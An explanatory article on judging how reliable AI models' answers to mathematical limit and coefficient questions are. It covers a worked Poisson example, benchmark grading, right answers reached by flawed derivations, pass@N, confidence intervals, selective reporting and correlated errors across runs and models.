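# How Far to Trust an AI Model's Answer to a Limit or Coefficient Question, and How Such Answers Are Checked

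## What a limit or coefficient question asks, and what a model's answer contains

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in reply to a prompt, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. People now routinely ask such models mathematical questions, many of which have one definite value as their answer. The model replies with some working and a value. Researchers who use models to calculate need to know how far to rely on that value when nobody has checked the working. So do the organisations that build benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions developers use to compare models.

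A limit question asks what value a sequence, function or ratio approaches. For example, (1 + 1/n)^n approaches e, about 2.718, as n grows. A coefficient question asks for the number that multiplies a given term in a series, polynomial or asymptotic expansion, such as the 10 that multiplies x² in the expansion of (1 + x)^5. An asymptotic expansion describes a function for large n as a sum of successively smaller terms, typically a constant, then a multiple of 1/√n, then a multiple of 1/n, and so on. Both kinds of question assume that the limit, or an expansion of the stated form, exists. This assumption is easy to overlook, and an answer that gives only a value doesn't establish it.

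### An example from the Poisson distribution

One sequence gives rise to both kinds of question. For each positive whole number n, let

a(n) = e^(−n) · (1 + n + n²/2! + … + n^n/n!)

The Poisson distribution describes counts of independent events that occur at a steady average rate. The quantity a(n) is the probability that a Poisson variable with mean n is at most n. It falls slowly as n grows, from about 0.736 at n = 1 to about 0.583 at n = 10 and about 0.527 at n = 100.

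The answer to the limit question is that a(n) tends to 1/2. A short proof uses the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent, identically distributed variables with finite variance, once centred and rescaled, approaches the normal distribution. A Poisson variable with mean n is the sum of n independent Poisson variables, each with mean 1 and variance 1. Subtracting n and dividing by √n turns the condition "at most n" into "at most 0". A normal variable centred at 0 is at most 0 with probability 1/2, so this is the limit of a(n).

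The sum in brackets is the beginning of the series for e^n. As O'Sullivan (2022) points out in *Ramanujan's approximation to the exponential function and generalizations*, the largest terms of that series are those for k = n − 1 and k = n, so the sum stops just where the terms are largest. A reader who overlooks that n also grows inside each term may conclude that the sum approaches e^n as the number of terms grows, which leads to the wrong answer, 1.

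The coefficient question asks for the number c in

a(n) = 1/2 + c/√n + smaller terms

or, equivalently, for the limit of √n · (a(n) − 1/2). The answer is c = 2/(3√(2π)), about 0.266. One route to it starts from an identity in the second notebook of the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, which O'Sullivan reexamines. Ramanujan compared the first n terms of the series with half of e^n and defined a number θ_n to make up the difference:

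1 + n + … + n^(n−1)/(n−1)! + θ_n · n^n/n! = e^n/2

He found that θ_n = 1/3 + 4/(135n) − …, so θ_n tends to 1/3. The sum in a(n) contains the whole of the last term n^n/n!, while Ramanujan's identity contains only the fraction θ_n of it. Hence

a(n) = 1/2 + (1 − θ_n) · e^(−n) · n^n/n!

Stirling's formula approximates n! by √(2πn) · n^n · e^(−n), so the final factor is roughly 1/√(2πn). Since 1 − θ_n tends to 2/3, the coefficient is 2/(3√(2π)).

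A second calculation also gives 2/3. *On monotonicity of Ramanujan function for binomial random variables* (2018) contains an expansion for the probability that a Poisson variable falls strictly below its mean b, which begins 1/2 − 1/(3√(2πb)). Adding the probability that the variable equals b, about 1/√(2πb), changes the coefficient of 1/√(2πb) from −1/3 to 2/3. However, that paper starts from Ramanujan's expansion, so the agreement checks the arithmetic but hardly tests the expansion itself.

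Finding the coefficient requires a more accurate analysis than finding the limit. Suppose someone wrongly assumes that a Poisson variable is symmetric about its mean. Apart from the probability of the mean itself, the probability is then split equally between the two sides, which gives the correct limit, 1/2. The same assumption gives a coefficient of 1/(2√(2π)), about 0.199, which is too small by 1/(6√(2π)), about 0.066, because it ignores the skew of the Poisson distribution.

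### The parts of a reply

Suppose a model answers the coefficient question with half a page on Ramanujan's identity and Stirling's formula, ending with c = 2/(3√(2π)). That value, the result the model states, is the final answer. The steps before it are the derivation, which the model offers as the reason for the final answer.

This final answer is in closed form, meaning an exact finite expression in standard functions and constants. The decimal 0.266 only approximates it, and countless other expressions round to the same three digits. Mathematicians also contrast a closed form with a procedure. Marsaglia's 1986 method computed the coefficients in the expansion of θ_n recursively, and O'Sullivan gives closed formulas for all of them.

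The reference answer, or answer key, is the answer that a benchmark holds as correct. The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether the model's final answer matches it. If the reference answer for c is written as √2/(3√π) and a correct reply writes the same number differently, a grader that compares the two strings character by character would reject the reply. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, in which the key is "(−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞)" and a grader should also accept "all real numbers except −4". The paper's benchmark of 400 olympiad problems with short answers therefore uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to extract the final answer from each solution and judge whether it is equivalent to the key.

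*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 50 unpublished research-level problems in theoretical physics. The team preferred not to use a model as judge, since that would add a source of error, so they turned symbolic answers into numbers. The original version of one question called for a formula for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, convert to photons in a solid. The team added values for the coupling strength, the refractive index and the other quantities involved, and asked for the rate at two given axion masses.

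### Why benchmarks ask for a value

The main advantage of short answers is that a program can check thousands of them almost instantly by comparing each with the correct value. Luong and colleagues chose problems with short answers for this reason, and reworded some olympiad proof problems so that each had one. *FrontierMath*, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems built by the research organisation Epoch AI with funding from OpenAI, follows the same principle. *First Proof* (2026), a paper on testing AI with research mathematics, notes that because a machine can grade such answers, developers can also use them to train models by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for outputs that pass a check.

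Someone has to read a proof to check it. In October 2026 First Proof (2026), the project that grew out of that paper, brought thirty expert reviewers to Carnegie Mellon University for two days to grade at most fifty solutions, from five AI systems on ten problems. Even then the outcome depends on human judgement, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement of a separate collection of open problems describes evaluating mathematical papers as "labor intensive and error-prone even for humans".

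A model may guess a short answer, and a limit of 0, 1/2 or 1 is easy to guess. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), published when Epoch AI launched its benchmark, required problems to be "guessproof", with less than a 1% chance of a correct guess without the mathematical work. The question about the limit of a(n) would fail that test. The coefficient question is harder to guess, and an examiner could make it harder still by asking for the whole-number part of 10^7 · c, which is 2659615.

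Two of the public examples in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* are questions of this kind. The first is a limit question about prime numbers. For a prime p, the order of 2 is the smallest positive exponent k for which 2^k leaves remainder 1 on division by p, and the order of 3 is defined likewise. The task is to find the limit of the share of primes for which the order of 2 exceeds the order of 3, multiply it by 10^7 and round down. The problem uses a truncated version of each order, because controlling the error terms in the natural version required an unproved generalisation of the Riemann hypothesis. The reference solution finds the answer by computer and separately derives a bound of 2.5 × 10^(−8) on the error.

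The second is a coefficient question in disguise. It asks how many essentially different quadruples of 1000 × 1000 matrices satisfy certain algebraic relations. The solution shows that this equals the number of ways to write 1000 as a sum of 1s, 4s, 5s and 6s, where the 1s, 4s and 5s each come in two varieties. That number is the coefficient of t^1000 in

1/((1 − t)² (1 − t⁴)² (1 − t⁵)² (1 − t⁶))

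which is 625243878951. Nobody would hit on it by chance, although a model could reach it by guessing the right series and letting a computer expand it.

### From prompt to score

The current version of the benchmark has 338 problems, 43 of them in an especially difficult set called Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* includes the full prompt, so readers can follow an answer through the whole process.

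The model receives the problem and the type of object expected, often an integer or an expression in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. It can reason in text and run Python code as often as it likes, with up to 30 seconds for each run. The whole conversation is limited to 1,000,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and after 660,000 the model must submit its answer in its next message. The model is asked to explain its reasoning before submitting and advised to check that the answer meets every requirement of the problem.

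What the model submits is a Python function named `answer`, which takes no parameters, prints nothing, contains no comments and returns the value. If the coefficient question stood in the benchmark, a correct submission could look like this:

```
def answer():
    from sympy import sqrt, pi
    return 2 / (3 * sqrt(2 * pi))
```

The benchmark's software runs the function, again with a limit of 30 seconds, and a script compares the returned object with the reference answer. A correct value earns 1 point, and a wrong value or a failure to submit earns 0. The explanation that the prompt requests does not affect the score, so a model can lose the point through a slip in the last line of a sound derivation or earn it by reaching the right expression through a false assumption.

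By late 2026 the strongest models answered nearly all such questions correctly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 97.6% on Tier 4. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5…*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026. GPT-6 Astra also got 49 of the 50 final answers right in TheoPhysEval.

### Four claims that one answer can carry

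A reader who sees "c = 2/(3√(2π))" under a page of working, with a point recorded beside it, may conclude that the value is right, that the derivation is valid, that the model can do this sort of problem reliably, and that the result is new. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

A match with a correct reference answer shows that the model's final answer is right, but not that its derivation is valid, as the symmetry argument for the limit of a(n) illustrates. A valid derivation does establish its conclusion, but that conclusion must answer the question that was set. In one TheoPhysEval problem, Chandra and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 had taken its initial data from a relevant published paper, although the prompt specified different data. In such a case, the final answer would be wrong even if every later step were correct.

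A single answer is little evidence of how reliable a model is. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to different results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* comparison included two runs of GPT-5 Pro, an older OpenAI model. Each run solved six problems, and together they solved eight, so only four problems were solved both times. Someone who saw just one run could not have told those four from the other two. Chandra and colleagues ran their full suite only once for each agent under each set of conditions, to save time and money, and they ask readers to interpret the scores with this in mind.

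Whether a result is new depends on the literature. The value of c is right and its derivation is valid, but the result is about a century old. According to O'Sullivan, Szegő in 1928 and Watson in 1929 had already proved bounds on θ_n, inspired by Ramanujan's claims. A result can also be only partly new. The problem about primes asks for a density that, according to its author, nobody had computed in the literature, but the method adapts an argument that Hooley published in 1967. Chandra and colleagues describe the results in their collection as strictly speaking novel and sometimes publishable, though "not pathbreaking". Epoch AI adds that an existing result, unknown to the mathematicians who tried a problem, may already supply most of the solution. When a value is new, there is no published figure to compare it with, which makes the first claim harder to check.

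## How often a right answer rests on a wrong derivation

A solver can easily get the limit of a(n) right by wrong reasoning. Suppose it claims that the Poisson distribution is symmetric about its mean, and concludes that a Poisson variable with mean n is at most n exactly half the time. Then a(n) would equal 1/2 for every n, and so would its limit. The limit is in fact 1/2, but the distribution is skewed, and a(n) is greater than 1/2 for every n.

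The error doesn't change the limit here because it affects only terms that shrink to zero as n grows. The skew of the distribution and the probability of the mean itself each contribute a term of order 1/√n to a(n), and the argument gets only those terms wrong. The coefficient c depends on exactly those terms, so a follow-up question about c exposes the mistake. If a(n) were always 1/2, c would be 0, but its true value is about 0.266. The more careful symmetry argument gives 0.199, which is also wrong.

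### Routes to a right answer

Researchers often call a correct answer with a flawed derivation a "false positive". In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted false positives into six types. They used a small model, Qwen3-4B, which they had trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers only. The model wrote four solutions to each of 170 problems, mostly from competitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of failure types, and four annotators with advanced mathematical training then examined the solutions.

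| Type | What happens | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive overgeneralisation | The model tests a few cases and asserts a general rule | It checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2, 3 and concludes that it always is | 21 |
| Outcome irrelevance | The error does not affect the requested quantity | It finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |
| Neglected preconditions | The model uses an operation without checking that it is allowed | It divides by x without ruling out x = 0, and the solution is x = 2 | 34 |
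| Unverified assumption | The model assumes a structure that happens to be the right one | It assumes that the triangle of greatest area is equilateral | 18 |
| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method produces the correct number | It cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Miracle step | The correct expression follows steps that do not lead to it | After some confused working, it writes x = 1003 | 21 |

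Some of these flaws are more serious than others. One extra line repairs a division by x, but the cancelled 6s cannot be repaired. The symmetry argument counts as an unverified assumption, as does applying a theorem whose conditions fail but whose conclusion happens to hold. The Poisson distribution is not symmetric for any n, but after rescaling it approaches the normal distribution, which is symmetric.

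It is tempting to guess a limit from small cases, since anyone who computes a(n) for n = 1, 10 and 100 will think of 1/2. Strong models also guess from small cases. One problem was to find the last digit of the sum of the 2023rd row in a triangular array of numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet computed some values, noticed that the 21st value of a key function equalled the first, and declared the function periodic without proof.

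Some coincidences depend on how the examiner asks for the answer. In an example from Mang and colleagues, the correct probability is 7/22 and the solver's faulty method gives 9/20, but the required answer is the sum of numerator and denominator, which is 29 in both cases. Fourteen fractions between 0 and 1 in lowest terms have that sum. An examiner who wants a whole number loses much less information by having the solver multiply the value by a large power of ten and round down, as in the FrontierMath question about primes.

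Errors can also cancel. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) describes a physics derivation in which a model put the wrong Jacobi symbol, a factor equal to 1 or −1, into each of two sums. The same extra factor appeared in both, and its square is 1, so the final expression was correct.

Another case from Mang and colleagues resembles the a(n) example. A point goes through six rounds, each made up of a reflection in the x-axis, a shift up by 2 and a reflection in the y-axis. It ends at (−7, −1), and the question is where it started. The model counted each move as a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Two rounds return any point to where it was, so the answer, (−7, −1), was correct anyway. Asking where the point was after five rounds would have caught the error, because the model's working put it at (7, −1) and the true position is (7, 3).

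Recall is harder to detect from the written solution. To test for it, the team had their model give a final answer with no working and checked its 64 most likely outputs. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. For problems whose solutions contained miracle steps, the figure was 83%, against 63% for the other types. The team suspects that many of these answers were in the model's training data and that it jumped to them when its derivation failed. They call the evidence correlational, and the test is lenient because it counts a correct answer anywhere among the 64 outputs.

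### What annotators found in the models of 2025

Early audits of reasoning models found that few right answers came with fully correct solutions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) summarises one by Mahdavi and colleagues, who examined solutions to 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). When the final answer was right, the whole solution was right only 12.5% of the time for OpenAI's o1, 14.3% for o3-mini and 0% for DeepSeek-R1. These models are now several generations old.

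Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, measured the gap on a wider range of problems. Their dataset, MathOlympiadEval, has 146 problems with a definite answer, taken from the IMO, the preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad and an online collection of olympiad problems. The solutions came from two early 2025 models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Mathematics graduate students judged the reasoning, and three of them reviewed each judgement.

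The final answer was correct for 117 problems (80.1%) and the derivation was sound for 58 (39.7%), so about half of the correct answers had a sound derivation. The contrast was sharpest for the 31 IMO problems, where 13 answers were correct but none of the derivations were sound.

The problems themselves probably explain part of this. Many olympiad questions ask for all functions that satisfy some equation, and the answer is often a simple function that a solver can find by trial. The hard part is proving that there are no others. In one solution that Mang and colleagues reproduce, the model made two failed guesses, then tried f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, checked the equation only at n = 1, and gave that pair as its answer, which was correct. Its attempt to rule out other solutions was worthless and included a wrong calculation.

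Guo and colleagues required every step to follow from the problem and the earlier steps, so even a true claim counted against a solution if it was unjustified. Their 39.7% therefore covers only complete, correct arguments, and some of the other derivations may have contained no false statements.

In September 2025, Mang and colleagues tested four leading models on 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with a sound derivation. People checked every solution. Among the correct answers, the derivation was flawed in 4 of 29 for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. These rates are too high to apply to ordinary questions, because the team chose questions where lucky answers were likely. The annotators noted that o4-mini often left out steps, which made its solutions hard to assess.

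### More attempts, more lucky answers

Developers often let a model try a problem many times. The measure pass@N counts a problem as solved if at least one of N attempts ends in the right answer, which makes a model much more likely to get credit for a lucky guess. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest widely used as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would hit a given answer within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

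In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared automatic scores for solutions by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Math models with scores from people who read the solutions and disregarded minor errors that did not affect the answer. The gap between the two scores persisted as the number of attempts grew. It was wider for pass@N than when a second model selected one solution to submit, and wider on harder problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics had a lower rate of flawed derivations than a general 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The study included none of the models that reason at length before answering, so its rates are of historical interest. Its point about pass@N still holds, because every additional attempt is another chance to reach the right answer through a flawed derivation.

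Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. The measure counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the working that a model writes before its answer, are correct. The team applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and to DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematical problems.

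The choice of measure changed which model looked better. Under ordinary pass@K, the original model caught up with and even overtook the trained one as K rose. Other researchers had taken this pattern as evidence that such training only makes existing abilities easier to draw out. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems for every K up to 1,024. Its lead was especially large on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the original model's training data ended. A smaller language model judged each solution's working several times, and the team checked by hand the problems that had some correct answers but no accepted derivation.

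Mang and colleagues are less satisfied with rewarding only final answers. They trained one copy of their model that way and another using a marking scheme written for each problem. On the 2024 AIME, with 1,024 attempts, the first copy produced at least one solution that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted as sound for 26.7% of the problems, compared with 62.6% for the second. The two papers are compatible, since answer-only training can improve a model but still be less effective than training that also rewards the derivation. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the marking schemes, and the team concedes that some of the gain may come from having such a strong teacher.

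### Measurements on newer models

The most useful recent figures come from Yeadon and colleagues. They selected 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very difficult questions, choosing ones that needed several steps of reasoning and had an exact answer. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution to every question. Physicists and language models separately looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements without knowing whether the physicists or the models had proposed each label.

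Of the 237 solutions, 83 had a wrong final answer, 130 had a correct answer and no error, and 24 had a correct answer and at least one false step. About 16% of the solutions with correct answers therefore contained an error. Most of these errors were minor. Eight were in explorations that the model abandoned or in claims that it later corrected, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic errors that did not affect the requested result. The argument for the answer itself failed in only two solutions.

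One of those two questions asked how many eigenvalues of a certain operator lie below 14. The model argued that all the non-zero eigenvalues come in equal pairs, and counted zero and one such pair. The two eigenvalues it counted as a pair are actually different, about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count of three was right. With a threshold of 11.82, the correct count would have been two, which the model's argument could not have produced. The other question asked, among other things, whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute is fitted. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls. Amplitude is the wrong quantity, but the frequency also falls, so the answer was right.

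Two failures in 154 correct answers is a far lower rate than MathOlympiadEval's half, but the two figures measure different things. Yeadon and colleagues counted any false statement, even one the model later withdrew, but not missing justifications, which Guo and colleagues did count. Guo and colleagues' problems also often had answers that were easier to guess than to prove. The labels are also uncertain. The two groups of annotators agreed 79.3% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, and they knew the correct answers, which may have made them more likely to miss subtle errors in solutions that reached those answers.

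*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) tests models on engineering problems generated from 150 templates. Each template is code that produces problems with new numbers and computes every intermediate quantity along with the answer. The current version tests eleven models, most from 2026, on 15 problems per template. A program recomputes the arithmetic that each model shows. It flagged at least one slip in 0.6% of the correct answers from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 14.3% of those from Claude Sonnet 5 and 23.2% of those from Qwen3-235B, the highest figure. The program has more chances to find a slip when a model shows more arithmetic, and Qwen3-235B showed the most.

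A domain expert examined 189 flags and found that 171 were real slips. But on solutions in which experts had marked the flawed steps behind correct answers, the check found only 36% of those steps, even with the help of a language model. It can't detect a misstated rule followed by correct arithmetic, so the flag rates are a poor measure of how often a model misunderstands the engineering.

*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 14 models. The highest final-answer score was 5.8 out of 10, and the average was 4.36 on a combined score that gives most of its weight to the reasoning. The apparently larger gap here is between the best result on one measure and the average on another. The reasoning score also falls when a solution has more or fewer steps than the reference solution, whether or not the reasoning is valid.

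The gap has probably narrowed. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* reports that it shrinks for the best and largest models, and the 2026 physics solutions contain few failures that matter. It is harder to say by how much, because the 2025 and 2026 studies used different problems and marking rules. Stronger models have also appeared since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

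### When the flaw matters

Someone who needs only the number can ignore a flawed derivation once another check has confirmed the value. For example, the limit of a(n) is 1/2 even if a solver is wrong about symmetry. If nobody has checked the value, the flaw matters more, because the derivation was the main reason given for believing it.

A wrong derivation also matters when somebody reuses the method. A person who applies the symmetry argument at n = 10 will get a probability of 0.5, but the correct value is about 0.583. Mathematicians usually want an argument they can build on, and *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), which evaluates the quality of proofs by language models, says that answers without a complete proof have limited value for them.

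People read a benchmark score as a measure of ability, so lucky answers can mislead them. In the comparison by Wen and colleagues, counting lucky answers was enough to reverse the order of two models. The risk is greatest when a model gets many attempts and the answers are short. It is much smaller for a single attempt at a question like the one about 1000 × 1000 matrices, whose answer has twelve digits.

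### Sound derivations that end in a wrong answer

It is also common for a sound derivation to end in a wrong answer. Suppose a solver derives the coefficient c correctly through Ramanujan's identity and Stirling's formula but moves π outside the square root in the last line. The solver submits 2/(3√2 · π), about 0.150, and scores 0. Another solver who relied on symmetry and submitted 0.199 would also score 0, although only the first understood the problem.

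EngTrace gives an idea of how often this happens, because its code provides the intermediate values. Among the four lowest-scoring models, wrong answers contained 46% to 59% of those values on average, when chance would account for at most 17.5%. Up to a quarter of a model's wrong answers contained all of them. Claude Sonnet 5 gave few wrong answers, and most of those contained every intermediate value. Experts who read 137 wrong answers from four models found that calculation errors were the most common type for each model. Mistakes such as a wrong formula or set-up were less common, especially on easy problems.

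Such slips make a model unreliable even on problems it can solve. The weakest model in the comparison, gpt-oss-20b, scored 80.8% on final answers overall, but it solved all 15 versions of a problem for only 31% of the templates. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 98.7% and solved all 15 versions for 87% of the templates.

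## How much weight an unchecked answer deserves

Someone who cannot check a model's answer can still estimate how likely it is to be right, starting from the model's record on similar questions. They can then adjust that estimate using other evidence, such as whether a second run gives the same value and how easy that value is to guess.

### What a record can support

GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right in TheoPhysEval. Its score of 98% is an estimate of something nobody can observe directly, the share of such questions it would get right if it faced a great many of them. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for that share. A common version, the Wilson interval, contains every rate p that satisfies

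|s − p| ≤ 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

where s is the observed score and n is the number of questions. For 49 out of 50 the interval runs from 89.5% to 99.6%. At the lower end the model gets about one question in ten wrong, and at the upper end about one in 280. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, report that GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 75 problems in their quantum field theory benchmark, and the interval for that result is 95% to 100%.

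These intervals apply only to questions chosen the same way. Chandra and colleagues asked experts, many of whom they knew, for problems that known techniques could solve and whose solutions the experts already had. The models could run code, search the web and work for up to eight hours on most problems. A physicist who gives the same model a routine research calculation under similar conditions can reasonably rely on the interval. The interval doesn't cover an open problem, a limit that may not exist, or a question typed into a chat window without tools.

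It doesn't cover other models either. On the same questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash got 34 right and GLM 5.3 got 21. Without web search, GPT-6 Astra got 46, which gives an interval of 81% to 97%. A difference of three questions could easily be chance.

Scores also vary between sets of questions. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol four attempts at each question in several physics benchmarks, after experts had corrected or removed faulty questions. The model was right in 87% of its attempts on a set of condensed matter problems and 79% of its attempts on the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

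An average also hides differences between questions. If the model had a 79% chance of answering each question from Humanity's Last Exam correctly, and its attempts were independent, it would fail all four attempts on about 0.2% of the questions. It actually failed all four on 10 of the 116, or 8.6%. So the model is very reliable on most of these questions and nearly always wrong on a few, and a user with a single question usually can't tell which kind it is.

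### Why announced successes are a poor base rate

Announcements of solved problems don't show how often a model succeeds. AI systems had solved several famous open problems by late 2026, but that alone doesn't tell a reader how far to trust a model's answer to a much easier question. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) writes that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that companies and researchers often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the computing cost and how much of the solution was already in the literature. A few months earlier, he had described the results to Quanta Magazine as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026).

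Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". In their own benchmark, the denominator is 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a program checks every inference. Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models resolved none.

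Adamczewski and Bloom then made many further attempts with the same model, some with larger budgets, and the number of conjectures resolved rose to five. Announcing only those five results would have been accurate and impressive, but it would have left out 172 completed attempts at 56 other conjectures, all of which failed. The success rate was 14 out of 20 attempts on the five resolved conjectures, but 7% when the other attempts are included. The total computing cost rose from about $20,000 for the original run to more than $220,000.

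Readers can misapply a figure even from a fair test. Tao cites the second round of First Proof, in which seven of ten research problems received a passing grade. A problem counted if any one of four AI systems passed, so someone who uses only one of them should expect a lower success rate.

People also usually check a result before announcing it, so announced results come mostly from successful attempts. An unchecked answer may come from a failed one, because a model that fails on a limit question can still state a value that looks much like a correct one.

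### When two runs agree

Suppose a user asks the same question in two separate conversations and gets the same value both times. Let p be the probability that a single run is right, and let c be the probability that two wrong runs give the same wrong value. The runs can agree because both are right, which has probability p², or because both are wrong in the same way, which has probability (1 − p)² · c. The probability that an agreed answer is right is therefore

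p² / (p² + (1 − p)² · c)

The result depends heavily on both numbers:

| Accuracy of one run (p) | Chance that two wrong runs match (c) | How often the runs agree | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 50% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 57% | 86% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 10% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 62% | 6% |

In the last row, a second run that agrees with the first lowers the chance that the answer is right from 20% to 6%. In general, agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is right by p/((1 − p) · c), so it raises those odds only if p is greater than c/(1 + c), which is about 47% for c = 0.9.

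The value of c depends on the kind of mistake. Two runs with unrelated arithmetic errors will rarely produce the same number, but two runs that both rely on the symmetry argument will produce the same wrong coefficient for a(n).

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured c directly by having two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, answer each problem eight times. Both models can answer with or without a chain of reasoning. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem matched about half the time on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 19% to 26% of the time on AIME problems. If p = 0.7, an agreed answer has a 92% chance of being right when c is 0.5 and a 96% chance when c is 0.2.

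Turning on reasoning raised c in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks. On MATH-500, the smaller model produced 339 distinct answers with reasoning and 522 without it. The models made fewer mistakes when they reasoned, but the remaining mistakes were more likely to repeat, and agreement was less useful for finding them.

### Where the independence assumption fails

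The formula treats the two runs as independent and gives every question the same p. In practice, some questions are easy for a model and others are too hard. In an extreme case, a model always answers the same 70% of questions correctly and always gives the same wrong value on each of the rest. Its runs always agree, so an agreed answer has a 70% chance of being right, the same as an answer from a single run.

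Real models fall somewhere in between. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) measured the correlation between errors, which is 0 if runs fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. When the same model answered twice, the correlation averaged 0.68 across five benchmarks. A correlation of r adds r · p(1 − p) to the probability that both runs are right, and the same amount to the probability that both are wrong. With r = 0.68, the four results in the table become 96%, 75%, 67% and 18%.

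The correction lowers the first two figures because the failures of a model with 70% accuracy are concentrated on certain questions, where a second run is likely to fail too. It raises the last two because a weak model's few successes are also concentrated, so if it gives the same answer twice, the question may be one it can answer. In the last row, however, an answer given twice is still no more credible than an answer from a single run.

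Ansari and colleagues describe two repeated errors. One question asked for the sum of the symmetry factors of three vacuum diagrams, pictures physicists use to organise terms in a calculation. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found the factors 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals to get 35/384 instead of adding the factors themselves to get 192. In another problem, three of the four attempts took a minus sign from a published paper that calculates a related but different quantity. The paper is correct, but the sign doesn't belong in the calculation the question asked for.

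The cause of such an error is in the question or the literature, so it is present on every run. Liu, Li and colleagues found that strong models still sometimes replace the result a question calls for with a familiar textbook one, or calculate a different quantity from the one requested. In TheoPhysEval, Claude Opus 5.5 reached a wrong conclusion about how fast an infinite series converges both with and without web search, so comparing those two runs would not have revealed the error.

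### Errors that different models share

Asking a second model from another company helps somewhat, but the two models' errors are still substantially correlated. In Liu's measurements, the average error correlation was 0.68 for one model asked twice, 0.52 between models of the same family, and 0.47 between models of different families.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched one third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

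Multiple-choice questions exaggerate how often models share wrong answers, since there are so few to choose from. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, also included benchmarks with numerical answers, such as AIME. They tested 38 models and adjusted for how tempting each question's wrong answers were to the other models. On their scale, 0 means no more shared error than chance would produce, and 1 is the maximum. Pairs of models that wrote most similarly averaged 0.17. The least similar pairs averaged 0.09, so even they shared wrong answers slightly more often than chance would explain.

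One TheoPhysEval problem with a numerical answer adapted a published calculation from five dimensions to four. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, which come from different companies, both used the paper's five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

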